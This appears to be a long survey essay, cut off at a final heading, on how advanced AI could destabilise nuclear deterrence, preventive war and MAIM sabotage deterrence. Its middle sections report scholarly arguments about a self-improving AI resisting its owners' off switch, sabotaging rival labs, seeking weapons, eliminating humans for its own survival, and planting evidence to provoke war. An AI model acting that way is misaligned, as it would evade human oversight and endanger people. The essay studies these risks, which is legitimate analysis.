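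The countermeasures are cheap. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, cloth on top of the mesh blocks cameras, and a defender could put up both within months. The defender could also build decoys. If a state with 100 launchers adds 400 convincing decoys, an attacker with 300 warheads to spare will miss about 40 of the real launchers.

An attacker might respond with satellites that detect exhaust fumes leaking from the mesh, and the defender might counter with sealed tunnels or electric trucks. By then the defender would have replaced a cheap force that could hide anywhere with an expensive one confined to a fixed network of tunnels, but many of the launchers would still survive an attack.

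None of this helps a state taken by surprise. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where an attacker can hit them as easily as it can hit silos.

### Command networks

Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order them to fire. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* assumes leaders need at least fifteen to understand the warning and give an order. A cyberattack that delayed the order further could give the attacker time to destroy silos and launchers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this the most plausible way for AI to stop a nuclear response, because even the best targeting won't help against a bunker 700 metres underground, but the networks connecting it to the weapons may have flaws.

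The usual defence is an air gap, which keeps a computer physically separate from outside networks. Air gaps can fail, as when Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, crossed one. Fearon suggests separating the systems more strictly and combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. He adds that a cyberattack would probably disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the network recovered.

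Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that event. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand, which could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership stopped responding.

### Missile defence

The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If each were fired at a different warhead, they would stop about 24. Decoys cost less than interceptors, so an opponent can usually overwhelm a defence for less than the defence cost to build.

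*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* relies on AI to reverse this. It estimates that automated design could cut the price of an interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, and that a state could put 100,000 small interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. For comparison, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system. The two systems differ, but the sixtyfold gap shows how much the lower estimate depends on AI transforming manufacturing as well as design. The first paper treats mass production as a central uncertainty because factory workers learn much of what they know by practice and never write it down.

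Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Fearon points out that smugglers get large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a state could use the same methods to hide small nuclear weapons near its enemy's cities. Russia has also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that no missile defence could stop, and says it tested one in October 2025.

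### What a 95% effective strike leaves

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nuclear-armed states had 9,745 warheads available for use in January 2026, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. It puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads and China's at about 620. SIPRI figures reported by The News, a Pakistani newspaper, imply that the United States has a stockpile of about 3,700 and that the United States and Russia each have more than 1,700 deployed warheads. China may have deployed up to 34.

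The table shows what would remain after a strike that destroyed 95% of each arsenal. In the last row, the attacker also has a missile defence that stops nine out of ten warheads, far better than any that exists.

| | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the stockpile | 4,400 | 3,700 | 620 |
| Survivors | 220 | 185 | 31 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,700 | 1,700 | 34 |
| Survivors among those deployed | 85 | 85 | 2 |
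| Deployed survivors that get past the defence | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.2 |

An attacker that achieved all this against Russia could still lose eight or nine cities. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think few leaders would accept that loss, and that leaders would attack only if they were certain of success.

By these estimates, China's deterrent is much less secure. If only 34 of its warheads were ready to fire when a surprise attack came, there would be about a 16% chance that at least one got past the defence. China keeps most of its other warheads in storage, so its ability to retaliate would depend on how many of those survived and could be mounted on missiles after the attack. If 31 warheads from the whole stockpile survived and China could launch them all, three would get past the defence.

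Averages are also misleading for submarines, because a submarine usually either survives with all its warheads or is destroyed with all of them. American officials have privately said that a Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear weapons. An attacker that missed that submarine could face most of China's deployed force.

An attacker would also find it harder to disarm several nuclear rivals than one. If it disarmed China, it would still face Russia's arsenal. If it had an 80% chance of disarming each country, and the two outcomes were independent, it would have only a 64% chance of disarming both.

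### A strike that nobody can test

Fearon thinks an attacker could never be confident enough to strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work together on the first attempt. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press counted 799 targets for an American strike on a Russia at low alert, and calculated that it would take 2,890 warheads. If success at each target were independent, the attacker would need a 99.987% chance of destroying each one to have a 90% chance of destroying them all. That allows for about one failure in 7,600 attempts, and no military could run enough realistic tests to confirm a failure rate that low.

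In a real strike, failures would be correlated. A mistaken belief about how to recognise Russian decoys could make hundreds of attacks fail at once. Exercises wouldn't reveal the mistake, and testing a cyberattack on the real command network might start a war. AI could produce better simulations, but Fearon doubts anyone could tell whether they were better, since there are no real nuclear exchanges to check them against. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be beyond any computer.

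*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reaches a different conclusion, estimating that a state could carry out a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s and requires only AI that automates most software and engineering work, not superintelligence. The first strike wouldn't have to destroy every weapon, because missile defence would intercept some of the surviving missiles. More accurate missiles might also allow warheads small enough to cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which could weaken leaders' moral and political objections to a strike.

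The plan is most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, when submarines are in port and mobile launchers are in garrisons. But it also depends on thousands of ground-based interceptors and a huge constellation in orbit, which nobody could hide. The defender would see the buildup and could keep its forces dispersed. An attacker could build openly and hope that its rival would surrender without a fight, but if the rival refused, the attacker would face the much harder task of disarming a country on alert.

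Much of the disagreement is about who would adapt faster. Fearon expects defenders to find cheap countermeasures, even without AGI. The analysis predicts that the attacker's AI would develop new methods of attack faster than the defender could counter them. Cheap countermeasures look convincing for mobile launchers, but less so for submarines, which take many years to replace. A reliable strike on Russia or the United States looks very unlikely without a long lead in AI and a transformation of manufacturing. China is more exposed, mainly because it keeps few warheads ready to fire.

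### When belief is enough

Even if Fearon is right, leaders might not believe him. RAND's collection extends Mueller's point about the importance of leaders' beliefs to nuclear forces: even if a disarming strike were a technical fantasy, fear that a rival was close to achieving one might still lead a state to attack.

A government that feared a rival's AI could undo its nuclear deterrent would find it hard to check. Winter-Levy notes that the United States could start using AI to process its intelligence without other countries noticing. China might be unable to tell an American system that could track its submarines from one that couldn't. The United States could not easily reassure China, since revealing the gaps in its sensors' coverage would also reveal what they can detect.

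Public statements can make the fear worse. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". Chinese or Russian leaders might reasonably take this as a warning.

False confidence is also dangerous. Lalwani imagines officials telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and doubts that the president would simply believe them. But during a takeoff, a president who had watched the same system make correct predictions for a year might trust it even on a question where its record meant very little.

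However, fear of losing a deterrent is a poor reason to use it. If a lagging state fired its nuclear weapons at the leader's cities, the leader could still destroy it in return. The weapons are valuable because they prevent an attack, so a worried government has more reason to protect them than to fire them. In the bargaining model, lagging states are restrained by the damage they would suffer in a war, and that should still restrain this state today.

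Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a more limited preventive attack. A threatened state might use hackers, conventional missiles or possibly small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that the leading state would not respond with an all-out nuclear strike. This seems the most plausible way for fear about deterrence to start a war deliberately. The steps a state takes to protect its weapons could also lead to war less deliberately.

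### From precautions to war

If a government learns that its rival may soon be able to track its submarines, its easiest response is to raise its alert level by sending more submarines to sea, moving launchers out of their garrisons and mounting warheads on missiles. This makes a disarming strike harder, but it looks much like preparing to attack, so the rival may raise its own alert level.

The government might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any explode. This protects missiles in silos, but it makes false alarms far more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year and a 1% chance of launching by mistake each time. Over ten years, the risk of an accidental war is about 10%. If shorter decision times raise the chance of a mistake to 3%, the ten-year risk is about 26%. A policy that prevents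 a deliberate attack could therefore still make nuclear war more likely.

China is already moving in this direction, for reasons that have little to do with AGI. Kristensen and Korda report that it is developing an early-warning system and that, according to the US Defense Department, it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. They think its recent deployments are meant to strengthen its second-strike capability. They also warn that missiles with several warheads put pressure on leaders to fire early, because one such missile can destroy the weapons in as many as ten silos.

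Leaders who fear assassination or a cyberattack may delegate launch authority. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American president, as far as the public knows, is the only person who can order a nuclear launch. An enemy with AI-guided drones might see this as a weakness, and the United States could respond by giving more officers the power to launch. Other states might build automatic systems that fire unless someone regularly enters a code to stop them. A desperate government could even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which missile defence could not prevent. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they make accidental or unauthorised use much more likely.

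A crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, could then make a pre-emptive attack tempting. Suppose a state counts suffering a first strike as a loss of 100, and striking first, which would bring a weakened retaliation, as a loss of 80. If it expects no loss when neither side attacks, it should strike first only if it thinks the rival is more than 80% likely to attack. If AI improves its targeting and cuts the loss from striking first to 40, this threshold falls to 40%. The rival can make the same calculation, and each side has more reason to fear an attack as the other's threshold drops.

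The pressure to strike first is greatest when each side believes it could destroy much of the other's arsenal. A laggard without that ability gains little by striking first. So two closely matched AI powers may have less reason for a preventive war than a leader and a laggard, but they could be more dangerous to each other in a crisis.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and that mutual fear during a crisis or the early days of a war is the greater risk. Two attacks in 2025 give some reason for optimism. Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers, reducing the usable fleet from about 67 to 60, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. In May, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both countries took steps to avoid escalation. But neither attack threatened a country's whole nuclear deterrent, so they are weak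 evidence of how a government would act if it expected to lose all of it.

### How much time would there be?

Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. If they adapt too slowly, their weapons are vulnerable for periods, even if better defences are on the way.

In a two-week takeoff, the leader would not have time to build new satellites or interceptors, so the main threats would be cyberattack and AI searches of the satellite images and sonar recordings it already had. A frightened rival could disperse its launchers, disconnect computers, delegate authority and adopt launch on warning, but it could not build submarines or bury new cables in that time. Most of the fastest countermeasures make an accidental war more likely. Nets and decoys are safer, but they may take months.

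A takeoff lasting a few years would give an attacker time to build new hardware. If a leader started on a submarine-tracking system on the same day that its rival started on new submarines, the rival's fleet would be vulnerable for one to five years, by the estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If the rival took a year to notice, its fleet would be vulnerable for longer. The rival might reduce the danger by using decoys or relying more on its mobile launchers until the new submarines were ready.

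Governments already struggle to meet much easier schedules. The first American Columbia-class submarine is 17 months late and won't begin patrols until at least 2031. Russia's new Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. Delays like these would hold up an attacker's satellites and interceptors too. But AI might speed up factories and procurement as well as research. If it did so for the leader first, the defender would lose much of the protection that slow manufacturing now gives it.

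## What if the rival is an AI system and not a state?

In the scenarios so far, the attacker is a government using AI. But if developers lost control of a powerful AI, the AI itself could become the rival whose strength was growing too fast. Rendall and colleagues count this loss of control as a third danger of an AI race, alongside defeat and war. A superintelligence that escaped human control might end up ruling states, just as a state with superintelligence might end up ruling the others.

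### Why an AI might seek military power

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that almost any self-improving AI with large enough goals would try to arm itself. They build on Omohundro (2008), who argued that very different AI systems would pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Turchin and Denkenberger add military power to the list, defining it as the means to kill opponents or change their will without negotiating. This includes hacking and propaganda as well as missiles.

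The argument doesn't require the AI to be hostile. Suppose its goal is to protect everyone on Earth. It can't be sure of doing this while somebody else is able to stop it, and Turchin and Denkenberger list four kinds of opponent that might:

- its owners, who could switch it off
- states, especially the superpowers
- other teams that are about to build an AI of their own
- other advanced AIs, if any already exist

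They think stopping the other teams would probably be more urgent than disarming states, because a rival AI could be much harder to fight. The first steps might be small, such as erasing hard drives, inserting errors into code or phoning researchers late at night to intimidate them.

The AI's makers might also want it to have weapons. An AI that rebels early has to escape and improve itself at the same time, which is hard because escaping is easier for a small program that monitors its surroundings, while self-improvement takes a larger program and long uninterrupted work. An AI whose owners help it doesn't have to escape while it improves itself, so it should develop faster. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that the first AI to become very powerful would probably belong to people who wanted to use it for domination, most likely a military. The AI might still turn on its owners later.

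Most of Turchin and Denkenberger's evidence is historical analogy. The Soviet Union, for example, set out to improve workers' lives and then spent a huge share of its resources on arms. The argument also depends on the AI having goals without limits, since an AI that only had to design a bridge would have no need to defeat anyone. They reply that an AI without larger ambitions would have little effect on world events, or would lose to one that had them. But an AI that began to arm itself would alarm every government and rival AI that noticed, so seeking weapons early could get it switched off.

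### How speed and numbers change the fight

Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that each succeed at a random time within the same year. The second AI would then arrive about eight hours after the first. They acknowledge that most real teams work on narrow AI. The number of companies near the frontier today is much closer to five, which would make the average gap two months.

The table extends their example. It shows the chance that a second AI begins its takeoff before the first has finished.

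| Length of the first takeoff | Five teams | 1,000 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| Two weeks | 18% | Almost 100% |
| Six months | 97% | Almost 100% |

With few teams, takeoff speed largely determines whether the first AI has a rival. These figures assume that the teams don't react to each other. In practice, a team that learned a competitor had started might launch its own AI before it was ready, which would make simultaneous takeoffs more likely.

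A second AI would matter less if the first kept extending its lead. Bostrom expects that lead to grow because he thinks further improvements will get easier. Turchin and Denkenberger also cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that intelligence may improve more and more slowly, which would let later systems catch up.

If one AI gets far ahead, it might win through hacking or manipulation and kill few people, though everyone else would lose control of their future. If several AIs are closely matched, Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to invest more in destructive weapons. An early-stage AI might provoke a nuclear war or release a simple engineered disease to stop rivals from appearing, whereas a more advanced one could probably take over without killing anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger argue more broadly in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial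 Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at each level of AI power.

If they are right, the risk of open violence is greatest when an AI is strong enough to fight but too weak to win easily. A slow takeoff would prolong this stage. This reason to worry about slow takeoffs doesn't arise in the bargaining model of two states, where gradual change made a peaceful settlement easier.

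Even two AIs that cared about people might fight. They could show each other their source code to prove their intentions, but either might suspect that the other's code was fake. They might then build up weapons as a precaution, and if they fought, people could die because the computers running the AIs would be in or near cities.

Turchin and Denkenberger therefore look for ways to avoid a takeover. They suggest banning advanced AI, creating a limited AI under international control to police the rest, or building so many AIs that none can dominate. They also consider designing AIs that never adopt new subgoals, but call this a local solution because somebody else's AI could gain an advantage by ignoring the restriction.

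### Could humans and an AI strike a bargain?

A comment under the online essay *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* links the hope that AIs would compromise with humans to a view common among social scientists, that war usually brings heavy losses. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein tests this hope with Fearon's theory. He considers AIs that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with human goals.

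In his version of the model, the two sides contest a pot of resources worth 1. If each has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. If they settle, they have an extra 0.2 to share.

The surplus disappears if both sides are too confident. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 0.56, for a total of at least 1.12. If war causes losses of this size, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

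Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. AI benchmark scores are a poor guide to the odds in a war, and humans and AIs have never fought one. AIs may also analyse the same evidence differently, and many people may assume that AIs will always be obedient tools. If humans were certain of victory, they would demand a share of at least 0.8, and the AIs would accept only if they put their own chance of winning at 25% or less.

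*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such failures come from the parties' incentives and not from a lack of ability, so more capable AIs might still run into them.

#### Who would attack first?

People might attack because they expected the AIs to keep getting stronger. In the earlier bargaining model, a declining state with a 60% chance of victory attacked if that chance was about to fall by more than seven percentage points in one round. Goldstein notes that AI systems sometimes gain new abilities suddenly as developers train them with more computing power, so one training run might reduce people's chance of victory by more than that. The AIs could foresee the attack and strike first.

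Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, considers an AI that deliberately tries to eliminate people because it has come to see them as a threat to its existence. He thinks earlier writers neglected this kind of conflict. They mostly worried about an AI that pursued its assigned objective in a harmful way nobody had anticipated.

The most obvious compromises would shift the balance of power. People would want a reliable off switch, but an AI that accepted one would be at their mercy. The AI would probably want freedom to improve itself, and even a limited right to do so would strengthen it in the next negotiation.

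If a war did start, it might also be hard to limit. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war:

- Both get 0.4 if both choose limited war.
- Both get 0.1 if both choose total war.
- If they choose differently, the side that chose total war gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing.

With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often held back by relying on obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no civilians or territory for people to spare in return. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for instance by giving AIs their own territory or publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster that people would destroy if AIs attacked that city.

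#### What the model assumes

Goldstein treats the AIs as one side, but they might quarrel with each other as much as with people. He answers that AIs could organise through online voting, pooled money and mutual protection, and that even a loosely coordinated group could fight a guerrilla war. This is possible, but it would take time, and people could try to prevent it. For example, Goldstein himself suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, to make it harder for them to coordinate.

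The model also applies only while the two sides are comparable in strength. Goldstein excludes AIs that are dramatically more powerful than humans because they would have little reason to bargain. In a two-week takeoff, the period in which a bargain made sense might last only days.

The model helps explain whether there would be a war, but a peaceful bargain could still be terrible for people. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are fighting over. The AI would accept any deal that left people with up to 24%, and people would do better to accept anything above 4% than to fight. If the AI became able to win while destroying only 2%, it would concede at most about 7%.

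### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025 RAND ran an exercise to see how American officials might respond to AI systems outside human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, called Robot Insurgency. Each run lasted two hours and had a different group of players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience.

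The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president. They first learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible.

In every run, the players discussed who had probably done it, because the answer changed what they wanted to do:

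| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

The players saw these responses as incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it to help secure the world's networks. But they found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

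The second half of the exercise was set one week later. The players learned that the attackers were autonomous AI agents, which had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. All four groups now wanted to work with other countries, including China, and to attack the AI, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet links they would need to coordinate.

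The exercise is good evidence that officials would find the question of blame central, since it came up every time. It is weaker evidence about what would happen next, because nobody played China, so no player could refuse to cooperate on China's behalf or mistake an American precaution for an attack. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs, and their report describes the discussions without counting how many players favoured each option.

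### Nuclear weapons against a rogue AI

A nuclear weapon detonated in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could use such pulses against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He considers only extreme cases, and only methods that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone.

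Near its peak, the fast part of the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the pulse's strength tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Only setting off a weapon would show how much equipment would survive.

Each detonation would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The United States has enough deployed warheads for that, but it would need suitable designs and missiles that could deliver them. The attacker would also have to wait an unknown time between detonations for the atmosphere to recover.

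The plan would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. The pulses could wreck power grids and communications that people would need to survive and keep fighting, while the AI might recover from backups or use shielded robots. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating, even though the attack would look exactly like a first strike to them. Their survivable nuclear forces, which normally discourage an attack, would make this one more dangerous for the country that launched it.

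Vermeer concludes that all these conditions are extremely unlikely to hold, especially for a global attack, and that the pulse may not be a viable option. If officials knew where the AI was running, they could instead cut the power to those data centres, which would do far less damage and would not involve nuclear weapons.

The alternatives Vermeer examines are also weak. Shutting down the internet would cause enormous harm, and a capable AI might find other routes. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI without destroying it. He sees somewhat more promise in specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power, but nobody has shown that they would work, and people might lose control of them too. He thinks preventing a crisis, and planning with other countries before one happens, matter more than any of these tools.

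### Blaming the wrong party

RAND told its players who was responsible after a week. Real officials might have to decide without knowing.

Suppose an AI built in China escapes and damages the American power grid. Investigators might find Chinese code and traffic from Chinese servers. That evidence would fit an attack ordered by Beijing, an accident, or a third country using a stolen model. If American leaders count attacking an innocent China as a loss of 100, and failing to answer a real Chinese attack as a loss of 25, they should retaliate only if they are more than 80% sure that China ordered the attack. If they expect further attacks and raise the second figure to 100, the threshold falls to 50%. RAND's players similarly said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

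The opposite mistake would also be harmful. If China had ordered the attack and the United States responded by cooperating with China, American officials might show China which networks were vulnerable and lose time they needed to prepare for war.

A guilty government could also claim that it had lost control of an AI. An innocent government would say the same after a real accident, so the claim alone would prove little. To prove its innocence, a government could let foreign investigators examine the model and its records. But this might reveal how capable its AI was and how to attack it, so even an innocent government might refuse. If other states accepted the excuse without proof, they would encourage more attacks of this kind, but if they always rejected it, an accident could lead to war.

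Turchin and Denkenberger warn that a rival state might launch a preventive cyberattack or even a nuclear strike against a promising AI project, including one run by a private company. The project's leaders might respond by working in secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell a private laboratory from a military one.

An AI might exploit the confusion. A system too weak to defeat the major powers could gain from a war between them, and planting evidence that one had attacked another might be the easiest way to start it. A government that considered this possibility would have good reason to distrust evidence that conveniently implicated its main rival. But it would also know that a rival planning a real attack might be counting on that doubt.

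## Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a scheme for deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states could probably stop the project, since advanced AI depends on huge data centres and on laboratories with weak security.

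The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack. But MAD relies on the threat of retaliation, while under MAIM a state threatens to sabotage its rival's AI project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A MAIM attack is therefore a small preventive attack, and MAIM's supporters hope the threat of one will make a large preventive war unnecessary.

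### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

- spying on the rival's laboratories
- covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run
- open cyberattacks on data centres
- missile strikes on data centres and the power stations that supply them
- attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI

Starting at the bottom gives the rival several chances to back down, and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough.

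They also suggest ways to keep the arrangement stable. States should say in advance which projects they would attack, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. States should also let rivals inspect their facilities, which would make it easier to tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs a chatbot. They should avoid protecting their AI projects too heavily, because each side must be able to stop the other.

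Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the proposal blurs prediction and recommendation. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that it is both, arguing that states can already cripple each other's AI projects and would have reason to do it, and that they should preserve that ability as technology changes. Even if the prediction is right, the result might not be peaceful.

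The prediction depends on leaders believing that superintelligence would bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney note that China was only about six months behind the United States, might steal the leading models, and could protect its nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could become a huge one once AI systems did all the research themselves (an "intelligence recursion"). They also think governments would need little persuading to prepare, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and plan cyberattacks against them.

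*Refining MAIM* (2025) is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It tests MAIM against seven conditions drawn from deterrence theory. Three concern the red line, the act that would trigger an attack. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to communicate the line clearly and monitor it. The attacker must also have the ability and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must outweigh the gain, and the target must care about such calculations. MIRI concludes that MAIM fails several of these conditions.

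### Can a rival see what is happening?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would often misjudge each other's progress. Better algorithms are especially easy to miss. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Arnold also points out that AI development is spread across many laboratories, that states might publish false information to hide their progress, and that spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to copy it.

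A false alarm could lead a state to attack a harmless project. Suppose that 5% of large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that an intelligence service flags 90% of the real bids and 5% of the harmless projects. About 49% of the flagged projects would be real bids, so a state that attacked every flagged project would hit a harmless one slightly more often than a dangerous one.

More rivals would mean more false alarms. If each rival ran three harmless projects, the same service would wrongly flag at least one project 14% of the time with one rival and 46% with four.

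Arnold fears that uncertainty could also lead each government to attack first because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it is dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They argue that without MAIM, states would still spy, worry and miscalculate, but with no inspections or agreed escalation ladder.

This is a fair answer to the fear, but Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence, which would make it easier for a leader to order an attack on weak evidence. MAIM would be safer if inspections came before this change in attitudes. According to MIRI, that order is hard to arrange because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can begin with ordinary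 espionage and develop into formal verification later.

A slow takeoff would give analysts time to check their first impressions. It would also give laboratories time to spread their computing over more sites, a problem that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped AI-assisted inspection could deal with. In a takeoff of a few weeks, a government would have to rely on the spies and inspectors it already had in place.

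### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks's example of a red line is AI research fully automated by thousands of AI systems at once. He expects this process to take months and to be visible to rivals. MIRI objects that this red line is at about the last point when anyone could react. A company that already uses AI to write software might need to change very little to have AI do all of its research.

The line is also easy to approach in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, compare this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes so little at a time that no single step seems worth a war. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whatever its makers intended, and developers can keep improving it after training. Anthropic itself struggled to say when it had met its threshold for faster AI research, which is well short of full automation, and a foreign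 government would have had even more trouble.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague terms such as "reasonable". Governments could discuss particular cases as they arose, and if talks failed, a state could use a mild act of sabotage to signal that a rival had gone too far.

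The power grid is not a very close comparison, because everyone would notice a national blackout. If AI took over research gradually, there might be no equally obvious moment, and a state cannot be deterred from crossing a line it doesn't know it is near.

Time is the other difficulty. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Suppose a government needs a month to notice a recursion and another month at each of the ladder's four hostile steps to see how the rival responds, or five months in all. A six-month takeoff would leave enough time. A three-month takeoff would leave time for only two steps, so a government that doubted the mild ones would work would be tempted to begin with missiles. In a two-week takeoff, its only option would again be to attack before the takeoff began.

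A slow takeoff, lasting ten years for example, would give states plenty of time to use the escalation ladder, but it would also make the red line harder to enforce. A rival could advance in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing, and hardly any single month's progress would seem to justify an attack.

MIRI would move the line much earlier, to things that outsiders can count, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in *TIME* in 2023, calling for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. An early line would give more warning, but states would have to give up many of the benefits of advanced AI.

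### Would the damage last?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. The victim could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites, and a military project might go underground. MIRI adds that developers watch training runs closely and can restart from a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

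Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is more vulnerable than this. The best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that produce too much heat to hide underground easily. Powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the hardware and the chip supply would take time and money, so the threat of sabotage would slow a project even if nobody attacked it. The defender who answered Wildeford and Delaney also counts stealing a model as a kind of MAIM attack, because theft narrows the gap between the two states.

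How much a rival gains by delaying the leader depends on how much progress the rival makes in the meantime. Suppose the leader is six months from superintelligence and the rival is nine months away. The rival would have to cut the leader's speed by more than a third to finish first. If the leader retaliated and each side halved the other's speed, the leader would finish in 12 months and the rival in 18, so the leader's advantage would grow from three months to six.

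Mutual sabotage would therefore give both governments more time to negotiate without helping the one that is behind catch up. MIRI has seen something similar in tabletop exercises, where the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but both kept making progress.

Sabotage that delays a rival by two months would be very valuable in a two-week takeoff, if anyone could carry it out in time. In a ten-year takeoff, it would hardly matter unless the saboteur could repeat it many times, and the victim would learn from each attack.

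### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

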